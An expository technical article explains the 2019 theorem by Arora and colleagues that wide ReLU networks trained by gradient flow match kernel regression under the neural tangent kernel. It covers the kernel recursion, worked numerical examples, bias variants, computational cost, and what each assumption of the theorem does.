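# The equivalence of wide ReLU networks and kernel regression under the neural tangent kernel (Arora et al. 2019)

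## Wide networks, kernel regression and the tangent kernel

Neural networks and kernel regression are two ways of learning a function from examples. Training a neural network adjusts its many weights little by little until its outputs match the known answers. Kernel regression predicts the answer at a new point by comparing that point with every training example, using a fixed measure of similarity called a kernel, and it only requires solving a system of linear equations. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora et al. 2019) proved that, for one family of networks, the two methods give almost the same prediction if the network is wide enough and training runs to the end. The kernel in this theorem, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), depends on the network's design and the distribution of its starting weights, but not on the answers in the training data.

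The equivalence appeals to theorists because kernel regression is much easier to analyse than a neural network. A network's error is a non-convex function of its weights, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck. The corresponding kernel problem is convex and has an explicit solution. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) credits this line of work with a resurgence in the study of kernel regression, since results about the kernel method now carry over to sufficiently wide networks.

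### The network and its scaling

The theorem concerns fully connected networks, in which each unit of a layer receives the outputs of all units in the layer before. The input x is a vector of d numbers. There are L hidden layers with m units each, and m is the width of the network. Starting from g⁽⁰⁾ = x, hidden layer h computes

f⁽ʰ⁾ = W⁽ʰ⁾ g⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾ and then g⁽ʰ⁾ = √(2/m) · max(0, f⁽ʰ⁾),

where W⁽ʰ⁾ is a matrix of weights. The function max(0, z), applied to each unit separately, is the rectified linear unit or ReLU: it passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A last row of weights turns the final hidden layer into a single number, the output f(θ, x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ g⁽ᴸ⁾, with θ standing for all the weights together. There are no biases (constants that many networks add at each unit). Every weight starts as an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, with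 mean 0 and variance 1.

The factor √(2/m) keeps the average squared length of g⁽ʰ⁾ at initialization equal to the squared length of the input, at every depth. The squared length of a layer of m units is a sum of m terms, so it would grow with the width if it were not divided by m. The 2 compensates for the ReLU, which halves the mean square of a symmetric distribution by setting negative values to zero. For example, if z is standard normal, the average of max(0, z)² is ½.

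Most deep learning software leaves out the explicit factor and draws smaller random weights instead. Networks under the two conventions can represent the same functions and can start from the same random ones, but they train differently. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) point out in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that the explicit factor also shrinks the derivative of the output with respect to each weight, so a gradient step of a given size has less effect in a wide layer. They used a learning rate (the size of the gradient step) of 1.0 in their experiments, which they estimated to be similar to a learning rate of 0.01 in a conventional network of width 100. The explicit factor is now known as the NTK parameterisation, and the derivation of the kernel relies on it.

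The training data consist of n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, the numbers that the network should output. Training minimises the squared loss

ℓ(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent lowers this loss by repeatedly moving the weights a short way in the direction of steepest descent. The theorem uses gradient flow, the idealised version with infinitesimal steps, in which the weights follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇ℓ(θ) in continuous time t.

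### Kernel regression and the ridge penalty

A kernel K(x, x′) assigns a number to each pair of inputs, and a high value means that the two count as similar. Let H be the n by n table of kernel values between training inputs, and k(x) the list of kernel values between a new input x and each of them. Kernel regression then predicts

k(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ y = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ), with α = H⁻¹y.

The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, with weights α that do not depend on x and can be negative. Multiplying by H⁻¹ corrects for similarity among the training points and makes the predictor return exactly yᵢ at xᵢ.

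The same formula also has a geometric interpretation, which is more useful for neural networks. A valid kernel is an inner product K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) for some map φ from inputs to feature vectors, which may be infinite-dimensional. A predictor that is linear in these features has the form φ(x)·β. With more features than examples, many vectors β fit all the labels, and kernel regression selects the shortest. Any fitting β is the sum of a linear combination of φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ) and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part adds length without changing the predictions on the training data, so the shortest fit has the form β = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ). Requiring it to match the labels gives Hα = y, which is the formula above.

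Kernel *ridge* regression relaxes the demand for an exact fit. It minimises

Σᵢ (φ(xᵢ)·β − yᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²,

where the second term, the ridge penalty, charges for the length of β. The solution is the same as before, except that H + λI replaces H (I is the identity matrix). A single training example is enough to show the effect. If K(x₁, x₁) = 1 and y₁ = 1, plain kernel regression predicts 1 at x₁, while ridge regression with λ = 1 predicts ½. The penalty pulls predictions towards zero and leaves some training error behind, which is often desirable when the labels are noisy.

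The 2019 theorem compares the network with kernel regression without a ridge penalty (λ = 0), which fits the training labels exactly. Describing the theorem as a result about ridge regression still has some basis in the literature. Jacot and colleagues accurately described the average prediction of an infinitely wide network as kernel ridge regression in the limit where the penalty goes to zero. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2019), a later paper that shares some authors with the theorem's paper, omits the limit and says in a footnote that equivalence "is only known for ridge regression". The footnote was distinguishing regression from support vector machines, another kernel method, for which no equivalence was known.

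### The tangent kernel

For a given input x, the gradient ∂f(θ, x)/∂θ is a long list with one entry per weight, recording how fast the output at x changes as that weight changes. The tangent kernel is the inner product of two such lists:

⟨∂f(θ, x)/∂θ, ∂f(θ, x′)/∂θ⟩.

A large positive value means that a weight change that raises the output at x′ also tends to raise the output at x. The kernel therefore measures similarity by how the network responds to training, and two inputs that look alike to a person may not have a large kernel value.

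For an actual network of finite width this quantity is the *empirical* tangent kernel. It is random at the start, because the weights are, and it can change during training. A network with one hidden layer shows why width removes the randomness. Write its output as f(x) = √(2/m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x), where wᵣ holds the incoming weights of unit r and aᵣ its outgoing weight. Differentiating with respect to both kinds of weight and taking the inner product gives

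(2/m) Σᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x) max(0, wᵣ·x′) + (2/m) Σᵣ aᵣ² (x·x′) 1ᵣ(x, x′),

where 1ᵣ(x, x′) is 1 if unit r is active on both inputs and 0 otherwise. Each sum is twice an average over m independent random units. By the law of large numbers both averages settle down to fixed values as m grows, and the total is the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′). Deeper networks have a limit of the same kind, which a layer-by-layer recursion computes. The table of its values on the training inputs is the kernel matrix H*, and λ0 denotes the smallest eigenvalue of H*.

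### How training becomes kernel regression

The tangent kernel matters because it governs how the outputs move during training. Under gradient flow the weights obey

dθ/dt = −Σⱼ (f(θ, xⱼ) − yⱼ) ∂f(θ, xⱼ)/∂θ.

By the chain rule, the output at training point xᵢ changes at the rate ⟨∂f(θ, xᵢ)/∂θ, dθ/dt⟩. Substituting the first equation into this gives

df(θ, xᵢ)/dt = −Σⱼ (f(θ, xⱼ) − yⱼ) ⟨∂f(θ, xᵢ)/∂θ, ∂f(θ, xⱼ)/∂θ⟩.

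Collect the n outputs into a vector u(t) and the inner products into a matrix H(t), and the system becomes

du/dt = −H(t)(u − y).

This is Lemma 3.1 of Arora et al. (2019). It holds for networks of any width, but it is of limited help for small ones because H(t) changes with the weights and nobody knows its path in advance.

If H(t) stays equal to H* throughout training, the equation is linear with constant coefficients, and its solution is u(t) − y = exp(−tH*)(u(0) − y). The error splits into components along the eigenvectors of H*, and a component with eigenvalue λ decays like exp(−λt). If λ0 is positive, every component decays to zero and the network fits all the labels. Components with large eigenvalues decay fastest. Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slow components, which are typically noisier.

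At a new input x the same calculation gives df(x)/dt = −k(x)ᵀ(u − y), with k(x) now holding the values Θ(x, xᵢ). Integrating from t = 0 to infinity, and using the fact that the integral of exp(−tH*) is (H*)⁻¹, leads to

f∞(x) = k(x)ᵀ(H*)⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀ(H*)⁻¹u(0)].

The first term is exactly kernel regression with the tangent kernel. The bracket comes from the network's random outputs before training and vanishes if those outputs are zero. They are not zero in a network with standard normal weights, so the theorem multiplies the network's output by a small constant κ.

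The argument still assumes that H(t) hardly changes. The one-hidden-layer formula makes this plausible. The derivative of the output with respect to any single weight is of order 1/√m, so if all the weights shift by about 1/√m in directions whose effects add up, the m small contributions change the output by order one. The weights start with a typical size of 1. At a width of 10,000, each therefore needs to move by only about a hundredth of its starting size, and the averages that make up the tangent kernel barely change. In a simulation by Jacot and colleagues with a four-layer network, the kernel stayed almost fixed over 200 training steps at width 10,000 but grew visibly at width 500. Training with nearly constant H(t) is called lazy training. Its opposite is feature learning, in which the tangent kernel changes substantially to suit the data.

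In the lazy regime, the network is close to a linear function of its weights but still non-linear in its inputs. The feature vector φ(x) is then the gradient at the start of training, and β is the displacement of the weights from their starting values. Because kernel regression finds the smallest-norm β that fits the labels, gradient flow on a network whose outputs start at zero finds the shortest of the small weight displacements that fit them.

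### Training the last layer only

An older correspondence between wide networks and kernels is easy to confuse with this one. Freeze all the hidden layers at their random starting values and train only the final row of weights. The network is then exactly linear in the weights that change, its features are the fixed outputs g⁽ᴸ⁾(x) of the last hidden layer, and its kernel is g⁽ᴸ⁾(x)·g⁽ᴸ⁾(x′). Because the final weights are independent with variance 1, this inner product is also the covariance between the network's outputs at x and x′ when one redraws those weights at random. In the infinite-width limit it becomes the Gaussian process kernel. (A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution, so that a covariance function and a mean describe it completely.)

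Arora and colleagues call such networks "weakly trained" and reserve "fully trained" for networks in which gradient descent adjusts every layer. Their theorem is about fully trained networks. The one-hidden-layer formula shows how the two kernels are related. The first sum comes from the outgoing weights and is the Gaussian process kernel, while the second comes from the incoming weights and appears only if the hidden layer is trained too. When x = x′, both sums tend to the same value, the squared length of x, so freezing the hidden layer removes half of the tangent kernel there. Freezing only some of the lower layers keeps only the terms from the layers above them. The small-data paper treats the number of frozen layers as a setting to tune.

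### From Neal to the 2019 paper

The link between wide networks and Gaussian processes long predates modern deep learning. Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, showed that a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian output weights becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. Neal (1994) had circulated the argument as a technical report at the University of Toronto. In this Bayesian approach, random weights represented prior beliefs about the function to be learned, and with suitable priors the network did not have to be small to avoid overfitting. Williams (1996), in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, derived the covariance functions for sigmoidal and Gaussian hidden units and observed that computing with an infinite network may be easier than computing with a finite one.

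Extending this to many layers took another two decades. In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) let the hidden layers become infinitely wide one after another and applied the central limit theorem at each stage. Each unit's input is a sum of many independent terms, so it is normally distributed in the limit. They used the resulting kernel for Bayesian prediction on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images. Their formula for the mean prediction has a noise variance where ridge regression has λ, so assuming noisy labels adds a ridge. They also found that the accuracy of networks trained in the ordinary way approached that of the Gaussian process as width increased. Their mathematics did not explain this, because it did not describe gradient descent on all layers.

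Jacot and colleagues defined and named the tangent kernel in 2018. They showed that in the infinite-width limit it is deterministic at initialization and constant during training. Their networks included biases, and they took the widths to infinity one layer at a time. Their proof for the training phase assumed a smooth activation function, which formally excludes ReLU, though they thought the restriction inessential and used ReLU in their experiments. Around the same time, several groups were proving that very wide but finite networks can reach zero training error while their weights stay close to their initial values. Arora and colleagues describe the tangent kernel as implicit in those papers. Their theorem combined the two lines of work in a bound for finite-width ReLU networks that holds for unlimited training time.

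"Arora et al. 2019" can refer to any of three papers by overlapping teams. The January paper, "Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks", uses the near-constancy of the kernel to bound the test error of two-layer networks. The April paper, "On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net", contains the equivalence theorem, which covers only fully connected networks. Its title refers to an algorithm for computing the tangent kernel of convolutional networks. The October paper, on small-data tasks, assumes the equivalence and tests kernel classifiers on 90 small datasets, mostly using support vector machines, to which the theorem does not apply.

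## Calculating the kernel and its prediction by hand

For ReLU networks, the infinite-width tangent kernel has a formula simple enough to evaluate on a pocket calculator. It uses two quantities per layer, one describing the signal as it moves forwards through the network and the other describing the gradient as it moves backwards.

### The recursion

Take two inputs x and x′ and a network that has not yet started training. In the limit, the values that a unit of hidden layer h receives on the two inputs, u and v, have a joint normal distribution with mean zero. Write Σ⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾ for its covariance function, so that u has variance Σ⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾(x, x), v has variance Σ⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾(x′, x′) and their covariance is Σ⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾(x, x′). The recursion starts from Σ⁽⁰⁾(x, x′) = x·x′ and then applies

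Σ⁽ʰ⁾(x, x′) = 2 E[max(0, u) max(0, v)]

once per hidden layer, where E denotes the average over u and v. The 2 comes from the factor √(2/m) in the network. Σ⁽ʰ⁾(x, x′) is the limit of the inner product g⁽ʰ⁾(x)·g⁽ʰ⁾(x′), and Σ⁽ᴸ⁾ is the Gaussian process kernel that describes training the last layer only.

The backward quantity has the derivative of ReLU in place of ReLU itself. That derivative is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so

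Σ̇⁽ʰ⁾(x, x′) = 2 · P(u > 0 and v > 0),

twice the probability that a random unit in layer h is active on both inputs.

Arora and colleagues combine the two by looking at one weight matrix at a time. The derivative of the output with respect to a single weight in W⁽ʰ⁾ is a product of two numbers: the activity that enters the weight from the layer below, and the rate at which the output responds to the unit above. In matrix form the gradient is b⁽ʰ⁾(x) g⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾(x)ᵀ, where b⁽ʰ⁾ lists those response rates. The inner product of two such gradients, at x and at x′, therefore splits into

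[g⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾(x)·g⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾(x′)] × [b⁽ʰ⁾(x)·b⁽ʰ⁾(x′)].

The forward factor tends to Σ⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾(x, x′). For the backward factor, the chain rule gives b⁽ʰ⁾ from b⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾: multiply by the transpose of W⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾, set the entries of inactive units to zero and scale by √(2/m). Each such step multiplies the inner product by 2/m times the number of units active on both inputs, which tends to Σ̇⁽ʰ⁾. The backward factor thus tends to the product Σ̇⁽ʰ⁾Σ̇⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾⋯Σ̇⁽ᴸ⁾. Adding up all L + 1 weight matrices gives the kernel:

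Θ = Σ⁽⁰⁾Σ̇⁽¹⁾Σ̇⁽²⁾⋯Σ̇⁽ᴸ⁾ + Σ⁽¹⁾Σ̇⁽²⁾⋯Σ̇⁽ᴸ⁾ + … + Σ⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾Σ̇⁽ᴸ⁾ + Σ⁽ᴸ⁾.

The first term comes from the weights applied to the input, and the last term comes from the output weights, which have no ReLU after them.

The backward step in this derivation assumes without proof that W⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾ is independent of b⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾, even though the same weights helped determine which higher units were active in the forward pass. Arora and colleagues replace the matrix with a fresh random copy and prove that, for ReLU, this makes no difference in the limit.

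Jacot and colleagues had written the same sum one layer at a time, as Θ⁽ʰ⁾ = Θ⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾Σ̇⁽ʰ⁾ + Σ⁽ʰ⁾ with Θ⁽⁰⁾ = Σ⁽⁰⁾. This form is easier to calculate by hand.

### Closed forms for ReLU

Suppose both inputs have length 1 and inner product ρ = cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Then

Σ̇ = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

Σ = (√(1−ρ²) + ρ arcsin ρ)/π + ρ/2.

(The 2019 paper prints x/2 for the last term in its list of facts about ReLU, which is a slip; its appendix on fast computation has an equivalent formula that is correct.)

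The formula for Σ̇ can be derived geometrically. A first-layer unit is active on x when its weight vector makes an angle of less than π/2 with x. The projection of the weight vector onto the plane of x and x′ points in a uniformly random direction, and the directions that activate the unit on both inputs span an angle of π − θ out of 2π. Σ̇ is twice that fraction, or 1 − θ/π, which equals 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π because ρ = cos θ.

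Deriving the formula for Σ requires evaluating an integral. Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, did this for a family of activation functions in which the step function has order 0 and ReLU has order 1. They reduced the integral over all weight vectors to one over the plane spanned by the two inputs, changed to polar coordinates, solved the order 0 case and obtained the higher orders by differentiation. They named the results arc-cosine kernels, of which Σ̇ has order 0 and Σ has order 1. Differentiating Σ with respect to ρ gives Σ̇, which provides a quick check of the formulas.

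Since Σ equals 1 at ρ = 1, the variances stay at 1 in every layer. The same formulas therefore apply to deeper layers, with the value of Σ from one layer replacing ρ in the next. For inputs of other lengths, Σ and Θ are multiplied by ‖x‖‖x′‖, while Σ̇ stays the same. Doubling the length of a test input therefore doubles the prediction.

Cho and Saul wanted kernels for support vector machines that would imitate deep networks, and they got their layer recursion by applying a kernel's feature map to its own output. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) objects that this composition makes no sense as stated, because the feature map's output may be infinite-dimensional while its input is not, but it confirms that the closed forms solve the recursion for wide random networks. In Cho and Saul's experiments, the multilayer kernels worked well only when the layers above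 the first used order 1. Cho and Saul suspected this was because only order 1 preserves the length of its input.

### Two training points

With one hidden layer the kernel is Θ = ρΣ̇ + Σ. Let the training inputs be x₁ = (1, 0) with label 1 and x₂ = (0, 1) with label −1. The test input x = (0.866, 0.5) lies 30° from x₁ and 60° from x₂. The calculation needs the kernel at four angles:

| Angle | ρ | Σ̇ | Σ | Θ |
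|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.833 | 0.881 | 1.603 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.609 | 0.942 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.318 |

At 30°, for instance, arcsin(0.866) = π/3, so Σ̇ = 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833. Then Σ = 0.5/π + 0.866 × 0.833 = 0.159 + 0.722 = 0.881, and Θ = 0.722 + 0.881 = 1.603.

The kernel matrix H* has 2 on the diagonal and 0.318 off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2.318, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1.682, so λ0 = 1.682. The label vector happens to be the second of these, and multiplying it by (H*)⁻¹ just divides it by 1.682. The weights on the two training points are therefore α = (0.595, −0.595), and the prediction is

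0.595 × 1.603 − 0.595 × 0.942 = 0.393.

The prediction is positive because the test input is closer to the example labelled 1. If a wide network started at zero output, its prediction at time t would be 0.393 × (1 − exp(−1.682t)), which is 0.320 at t = 1 and approaches 0.393 as training continues. An actual network starts with random outputs, so its final predictions scatter around 0.393 unless a small output multiplier keeps the initial outputs near zero.

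Ordinary linear regression through the origin gives 0.866 − 0.5 = 0.366 at the same point, so the kernel's non-linearity has little effect between the two training inputs. The effect is much larger on the far side of the circle, at (−1, 0), where the linear prediction is −1 and the kernel prediction is −0.189. Opposite inputs activate disjoint sets of hidden units, so Θ(x, −x) = 0 with one hidden layer, and only a small term from x₂ contributes to the kernel prediction at (−1, 0).

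### A second hidden layer

For two hidden layers, feed the Σ column of the table back into the closed forms and apply Θ⁽²⁾ = Θ⁽¹⁾Σ̇⁽²⁾ + Σ⁽²⁾. For the two training inputs, Σ⁽¹⁾ = 0.318 gives Σ̇⁽²⁾ = 0.603 and Σ⁽²⁾ = 0.494, so

Θ⁽²⁾ = 0.318 × 0.603 + 0.494 = 0.686.

The diagonal rises to 3, and the test values become 2.244 and 1.351. The prediction is (2.244 − 1.351)/(3 − 0.686) = 0.386, nearly the same as the previous prediction.

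When x = x′ and x has length 1, every Σ and every Σ̇ equals 1, so each of the L + 1 terms in the kernel equals 1 and Θ(x, x) = L + 1. Some authors divide the kernel by L + 1 so that these diagonal entries equal 1. This doesn't change the predictions of kernel regression without a ridge penalty, because the constant cancels between k(x) and (H*)⁻¹, but it does change the strength of a given ridge penalty.

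Depth also makes the representations of different inputs more similar. The two training inputs are perpendicular, with Σ⁽⁰⁾ = 0, but Σ rises to 0.318, 0.494 and 0.605 after one, two and three random hidden layers.

### Kernels for networks with biases

Many published kernel formulas are for networks with biases, which the theorem's networks don't have. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai et al. 2025) distinguishes three versions of the kernel. NTKA is the theorem's bias-free kernel. NTKJ is the 2018 kernel of Jacot and colleagues, which has random biases, divides x·x′ by the input dimension and leaves out the factor 2 in each layer. NTKB, the paper's own version, also has random biases, but its network has smaller initial weights in the first layer instead of an explicit scaling factor.

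Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, use a fourth convention, in which biases start at zero and a constant β sets their strength. For one hidden layer and unit-length inputs, their kernel equals the bias-free kernel plus β²(1 + Σ̇), so setting β = 0 gives the theorem's kernel.

Applied to the two-point example, with all the bias constants equal to 1, these formulas give:

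| Kernel | H* diagonal | H* off-diagonal | Θ(x, x₁) | Θ(x, x₂) | Prediction at x | Prediction at (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no biases (NTKA) | 2 | 0.318 | 1.603 | 0.942 | 0.393 | −0.189 |
| Two hidden layers, no biases | 3 | 0.686 | 2.244 | 1.351 | 0.386 | −0.159 |
| One hidden layer, last layer only | 1 | 0.318 | 0.881 | 0.609 | 0.399 | −0.467 |
| One hidden layer, biases from zero | 4 | 1.818 | 3.436 | 2.609 | 0.379 | −0.375 |
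| One hidden layer, NTKJ | 2.5 | 1.910 | 2.367 | 2.149 | 0.369 | −0.646 |
| One hidden layer, NTKB | 4.5 | 2.820 | 4.125 | 3.501 | 0.371 | −0.635 |

The choice of kernel has little effect on predictions near the training data, but at (−1, 0) the predictions differ by more than a factor of four. Any test of the theorem therefore has to compare a network with the kernel for that exact network, including its biases and scaling.

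Biases can also determine whether a solution exists. If six training inputs lie at 60° intervals around the unit circle and their labels alternate between 1 and −1, a bias-free network with one hidden layer cannot fit them exactly at any width. Because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the difference f(x) − f(−x) for such a network is always linear in x. Opposite points have opposite labels, so an exact fit would need this difference to change sign at every step around the circle, which no linear function does. The kernel matrix's eigenvalue for the alternating pattern is 2 − 2(0.942) + 2(−0.058) − 0 = 0, so (H*)⁻¹ does not exist. Zero-initialised biases with β = 1 raise this eigenvalue to 0.333, and a second hidden layer without biases raises it to 0.666. More generally, on the unit sphere, the bias-free kernel with one hidden layer has zero eigenvalues at all odd frequencies from 3 upwards, a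 result that Geifman and colleagues credit to earlier papers by Basri and colleagues and by Bietti and Mairal. Geifman and colleagues prove that the kernel with biases has no zero eigenvalues at any depth.

At small angles θ, the one-hidden-layer kernel is approximately 2 − θ/π. It has a sharp peak at θ = 0, like the Laplace kernel exp(−c‖x − x′‖), whereas a Gaussian kernel has a rounded peak. Geifman and colleagues show that on the unit sphere, the one-hidden-layer kernel with biases can express exactly the same set of functions as the Laplace kernel. The two kernels weight those functions somewhat differently, so their predictions can differ.

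### Storing the matrix and solving with it

For a fully connected network, computing a single kernel value takes only one inner product of length d and a few operations per layer. But H* has n² entries, and solving H*α = y by the standard method for symmetric matrices takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations. With 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the matrix takes up 20 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry and the solution takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations, which is manageable on current hardware. A million examples would need 8 terabytes and about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. In 2009, memory was already a limit for Cho and Saul at 12,000 examples, and with one of their methods they could process only 6,000 of them.

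Extra outputs require little extra computation because the same factorisation of H* can be reused for each one. For ten-class images, Arora and colleagues solve for ten label columns at once, with 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the others, and predict the class with the largest output. Each new test input requires n further kernel values.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides filters of q by q pixels across an image, and its width is the number of channels, or filters that each layer applies in parallel. Arora and colleagues extend the recursion to such networks by keeping a separate covariance for every pair of positions, one in each image, which gives P²Q² numbers for each pair of P by Q images. At each layer, the algorithm applies the ReLU closed forms to every entry, after rescaling by the variances, which are no longer all equal to 1. To account for the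 filter, it then replaces the entry for each pair of positions with a sum over the q² pairs of pixels in matching places in the patches around them. After the last layer, the kernel value for a plain convolutional network is the sum of the entries for pairs of identical positions. For a network with global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the output, it is the average over all pairs.

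Computing the kernel for n images of P by Q pixels and a network of L layers takes on the order of n²P²Q²L operations. CIFAR-10 images have 32 by 32 pixels, so each layer needs about a million entries for each pair of images, and about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ for the 1.25 billion pairs in the training set. Filling in the kernel matrix therefore takes far more work than using it to solve for the predictions. Earlier researchers had considered exact computation with pooling infeasible and had estimated the kernel from random finite networks instead. The exact algorithm is practical because nearly all of its steps act on each entry separately, so they run efficiently on graphics processors. Arora and colleagues ran it on all of CIFAR-10 for networks with up to 20 convolutional layers, and the best kernel classified 77% of test images correctly. In their pooling version, the first and last layers keep their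 random initial weights throughout training, so the kernel omits the two terms of the sum for those layers.

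## The 2019 theorem and what each assumption does

The equivalence result, Theorem 3.2 of Arora et al. (2019), compares two predictions at a single test input x. The kernel prediction is f_ntk(x) = k(x)ᵀ(H*)⁻¹y, as in the two-point example above. The network prediction, f_nn(x), is the limit of κf(θ(t), x) as training time t goes to infinity, where κ is the small output multiplier that keeps the predictions near zero before training.

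Suppose that the activation function is ReLU, that each of the L hidden layers has m units, and that

1/κ = poly(1/ε, log(n/δ)) and m ≥ poly(1/κ, L, 1/λ0, n, log(1/δ)).

Then every fixed test input x of length 1 satisfies

|f_nn(x) − f_ntk(x)| ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability refers to the random draw of the starting weights.

Here poly(…) means some polynomial in the quantities in brackets. For example, with a tolerance ε of 0.01 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, at least 95% of random starts lead to a trained network whose prediction at x is within 0.01 of the kernel prediction, provided κ is small enough and m is large enough. The width condition does not include ε directly, but a smaller ε requires a smaller κ, which requires a larger m. The input dimension d does not appear in the condition on κ or the condition on m.

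### What "equivalence" means

The equivalence is approximate for any actual network. Shrinking ε toward zero requires an ever smaller multiplier and an ever larger width, so agreement is exact only in the limit. The theorem also applies only to predictions. Two networks that start from different random weights end with different weights, even though their predictions at x probably differ by at most 2ε.

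The guarantee covers one test input at a time, and the 5% of random initializations on which it may fail can differ between inputs. A union bound extends it to N test inputs, since the probability that at least one input fails is at most the sum of the N separate failure probabilities. Requiring a failure probability of δ/N at each input therefore gives agreement at all N with probability at least 1 − δ. The conditions become only slightly stricter, because they depend on the failure probability through its logarithm. For δ = 1%, going from one test image to 10,000 raises ln(N/δ) from 4.6 to 13.8.

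Arora and colleagues note that the number of test inputs can be exponentially large. They conclude that a wide trained network generalises as well as its kernel, because the two predictors have nearly the same average error on a large random test sample, and that average is close to the error on new data.

A statement about most inputs doesn't need the union bound. If each input fails with probability at most δ, the expected share of failing inputs is also at most δ. With δ = 0.0001, at least 99% of random starts give a network that agrees with the kernel on at least 99% of the test distribution.

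These arguments all assume that the test inputs do not depend on the network's weights. The theorem does not cover a search through a trained network for the input with the largest discrepancy, which ranges over infinitely many points. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Arora and colleagues called the theorem a "uniform bound", which usually means a bound that holds for all inputs at once. The theorem states a weaker result.

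### A width condition without numbers

Arora and colleagues don't specify the polynomial in the width condition, either in the theorem or in its proof, so the theorem gives no usable width for any particular dataset. A polynomial in the number of training examples n could be n² or n⁶, which for n = 1,000 are a million and 10¹⁸. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper asked for the exponent and, after reading the reply, was "almost satisfied" and hoped for better rates in later work.

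Theorem 3.1, which the main theorem relies on, does have explicit exponents. It concerns the tangent kernel before training, for a single pair of inputs of length at most 1. If every hidden layer has at least on the order of (L⁶/ε⁴) log(L/δ) units, the empirical tangent kernel is within (L + 1)ε of its infinite-width limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant in front is unspecified. Setting it to 1, with three hidden layers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, gives about 42 million units per layer, or 3.5 × 10¹⁵ weights. The error bound is then 0.4, for a kernel whose diagonal entries are 4.

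The conference version of Arora et al. (2019) has L¹⁴ in place of L⁶ and a gap of ε in place of (L + 1)ε. For the same error of 0.4, it gives about a billion units per layer. The network is the same, so the difference comes entirely from the proof technique. The proof works at these widths, but much narrower networks may do just as well. An average over m random units typically fluctuates by about 1/√m, which suggests that errors of 10% need hundreds or thousands of units rather than millions.

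### ReLU and equal widths

The proof relies on ReLU, but earlier limit theorems show the same phenomenon with other activation functions. ReLU helps the proof because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z) for any positive c, which makes it easier to control the dependence between the forward and backward passes. It also complicates the proof because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in the weights can switch a unit on or off and change the gradient abruptly. Jacot and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming a smooth activation function, while Arora and colleagues adapted perturbation bounds for ReLU networks that Allen-Zhu, Li and Song had proved in 2018.

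However, some non-linearity is essential. If the activation function were the identity, with the layer scaling adjusted to match, the kernel would be (L + 1) x·x′. The kernel matrix would have rank at most d, the input dimension, so λ0 would be zero with more than d training examples. The network could represent only linear functions, which could not fit most sets of labels for that many examples.

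Assuming equal widths mainly simplifies the notation, since a single number m then gives the width of every layer. Theorem 3.1 requires only that the narrowest layer be wide enough. If one layer stayed narrow while the others grew, the averages over its units would remain random, and so would the tangent kernel. Very unequal widths are a milder problem. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* proves that feedforward networks of almost any shape become nearly linear in their weights when every unit has many inputs, provided that the largest number of inputs to a unit is at most polynomial in the smallest.

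### A positive smallest eigenvalue

The theorem implicitly assumes λ0 > 0, because the width condition contains 1/λ0 and the kernel prediction contains (H*)⁻¹, both of which are undefined if λ0 is zero. The reviewer who wrote of a uniform bound called this assumption a major concern and asked Arora and colleagues to discuss whether it is valid.

For the theorem's networks, λ0 is positive whenever no two training inputs are parallel, meaning that none is a positive or negative multiple of another. With one hidden layer, the part of the kernel that comes from the incoming weights is an inner product of features of the form

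φᵢ(w) = xᵢ if w·xᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise,

averaged over random weight vectors w. If this part had a zero eigenvalue, there would be coefficients cᵢ, not all zero, with Σᵢ cᵢφᵢ(w) = 0 for almost every w. Now move w across the plane w·xⱼ = 0 at a place where it crosses no other such plane, which is possible because non-parallel inputs have different planes. Only the j-th term changes, by cⱼxⱼ. The sum is zero on both sides, so cⱼ must be zero, and the same argument applies to every j. The outgoing weights' part of the kernel cannot lower the eigenvalues, and neither can additional layers.

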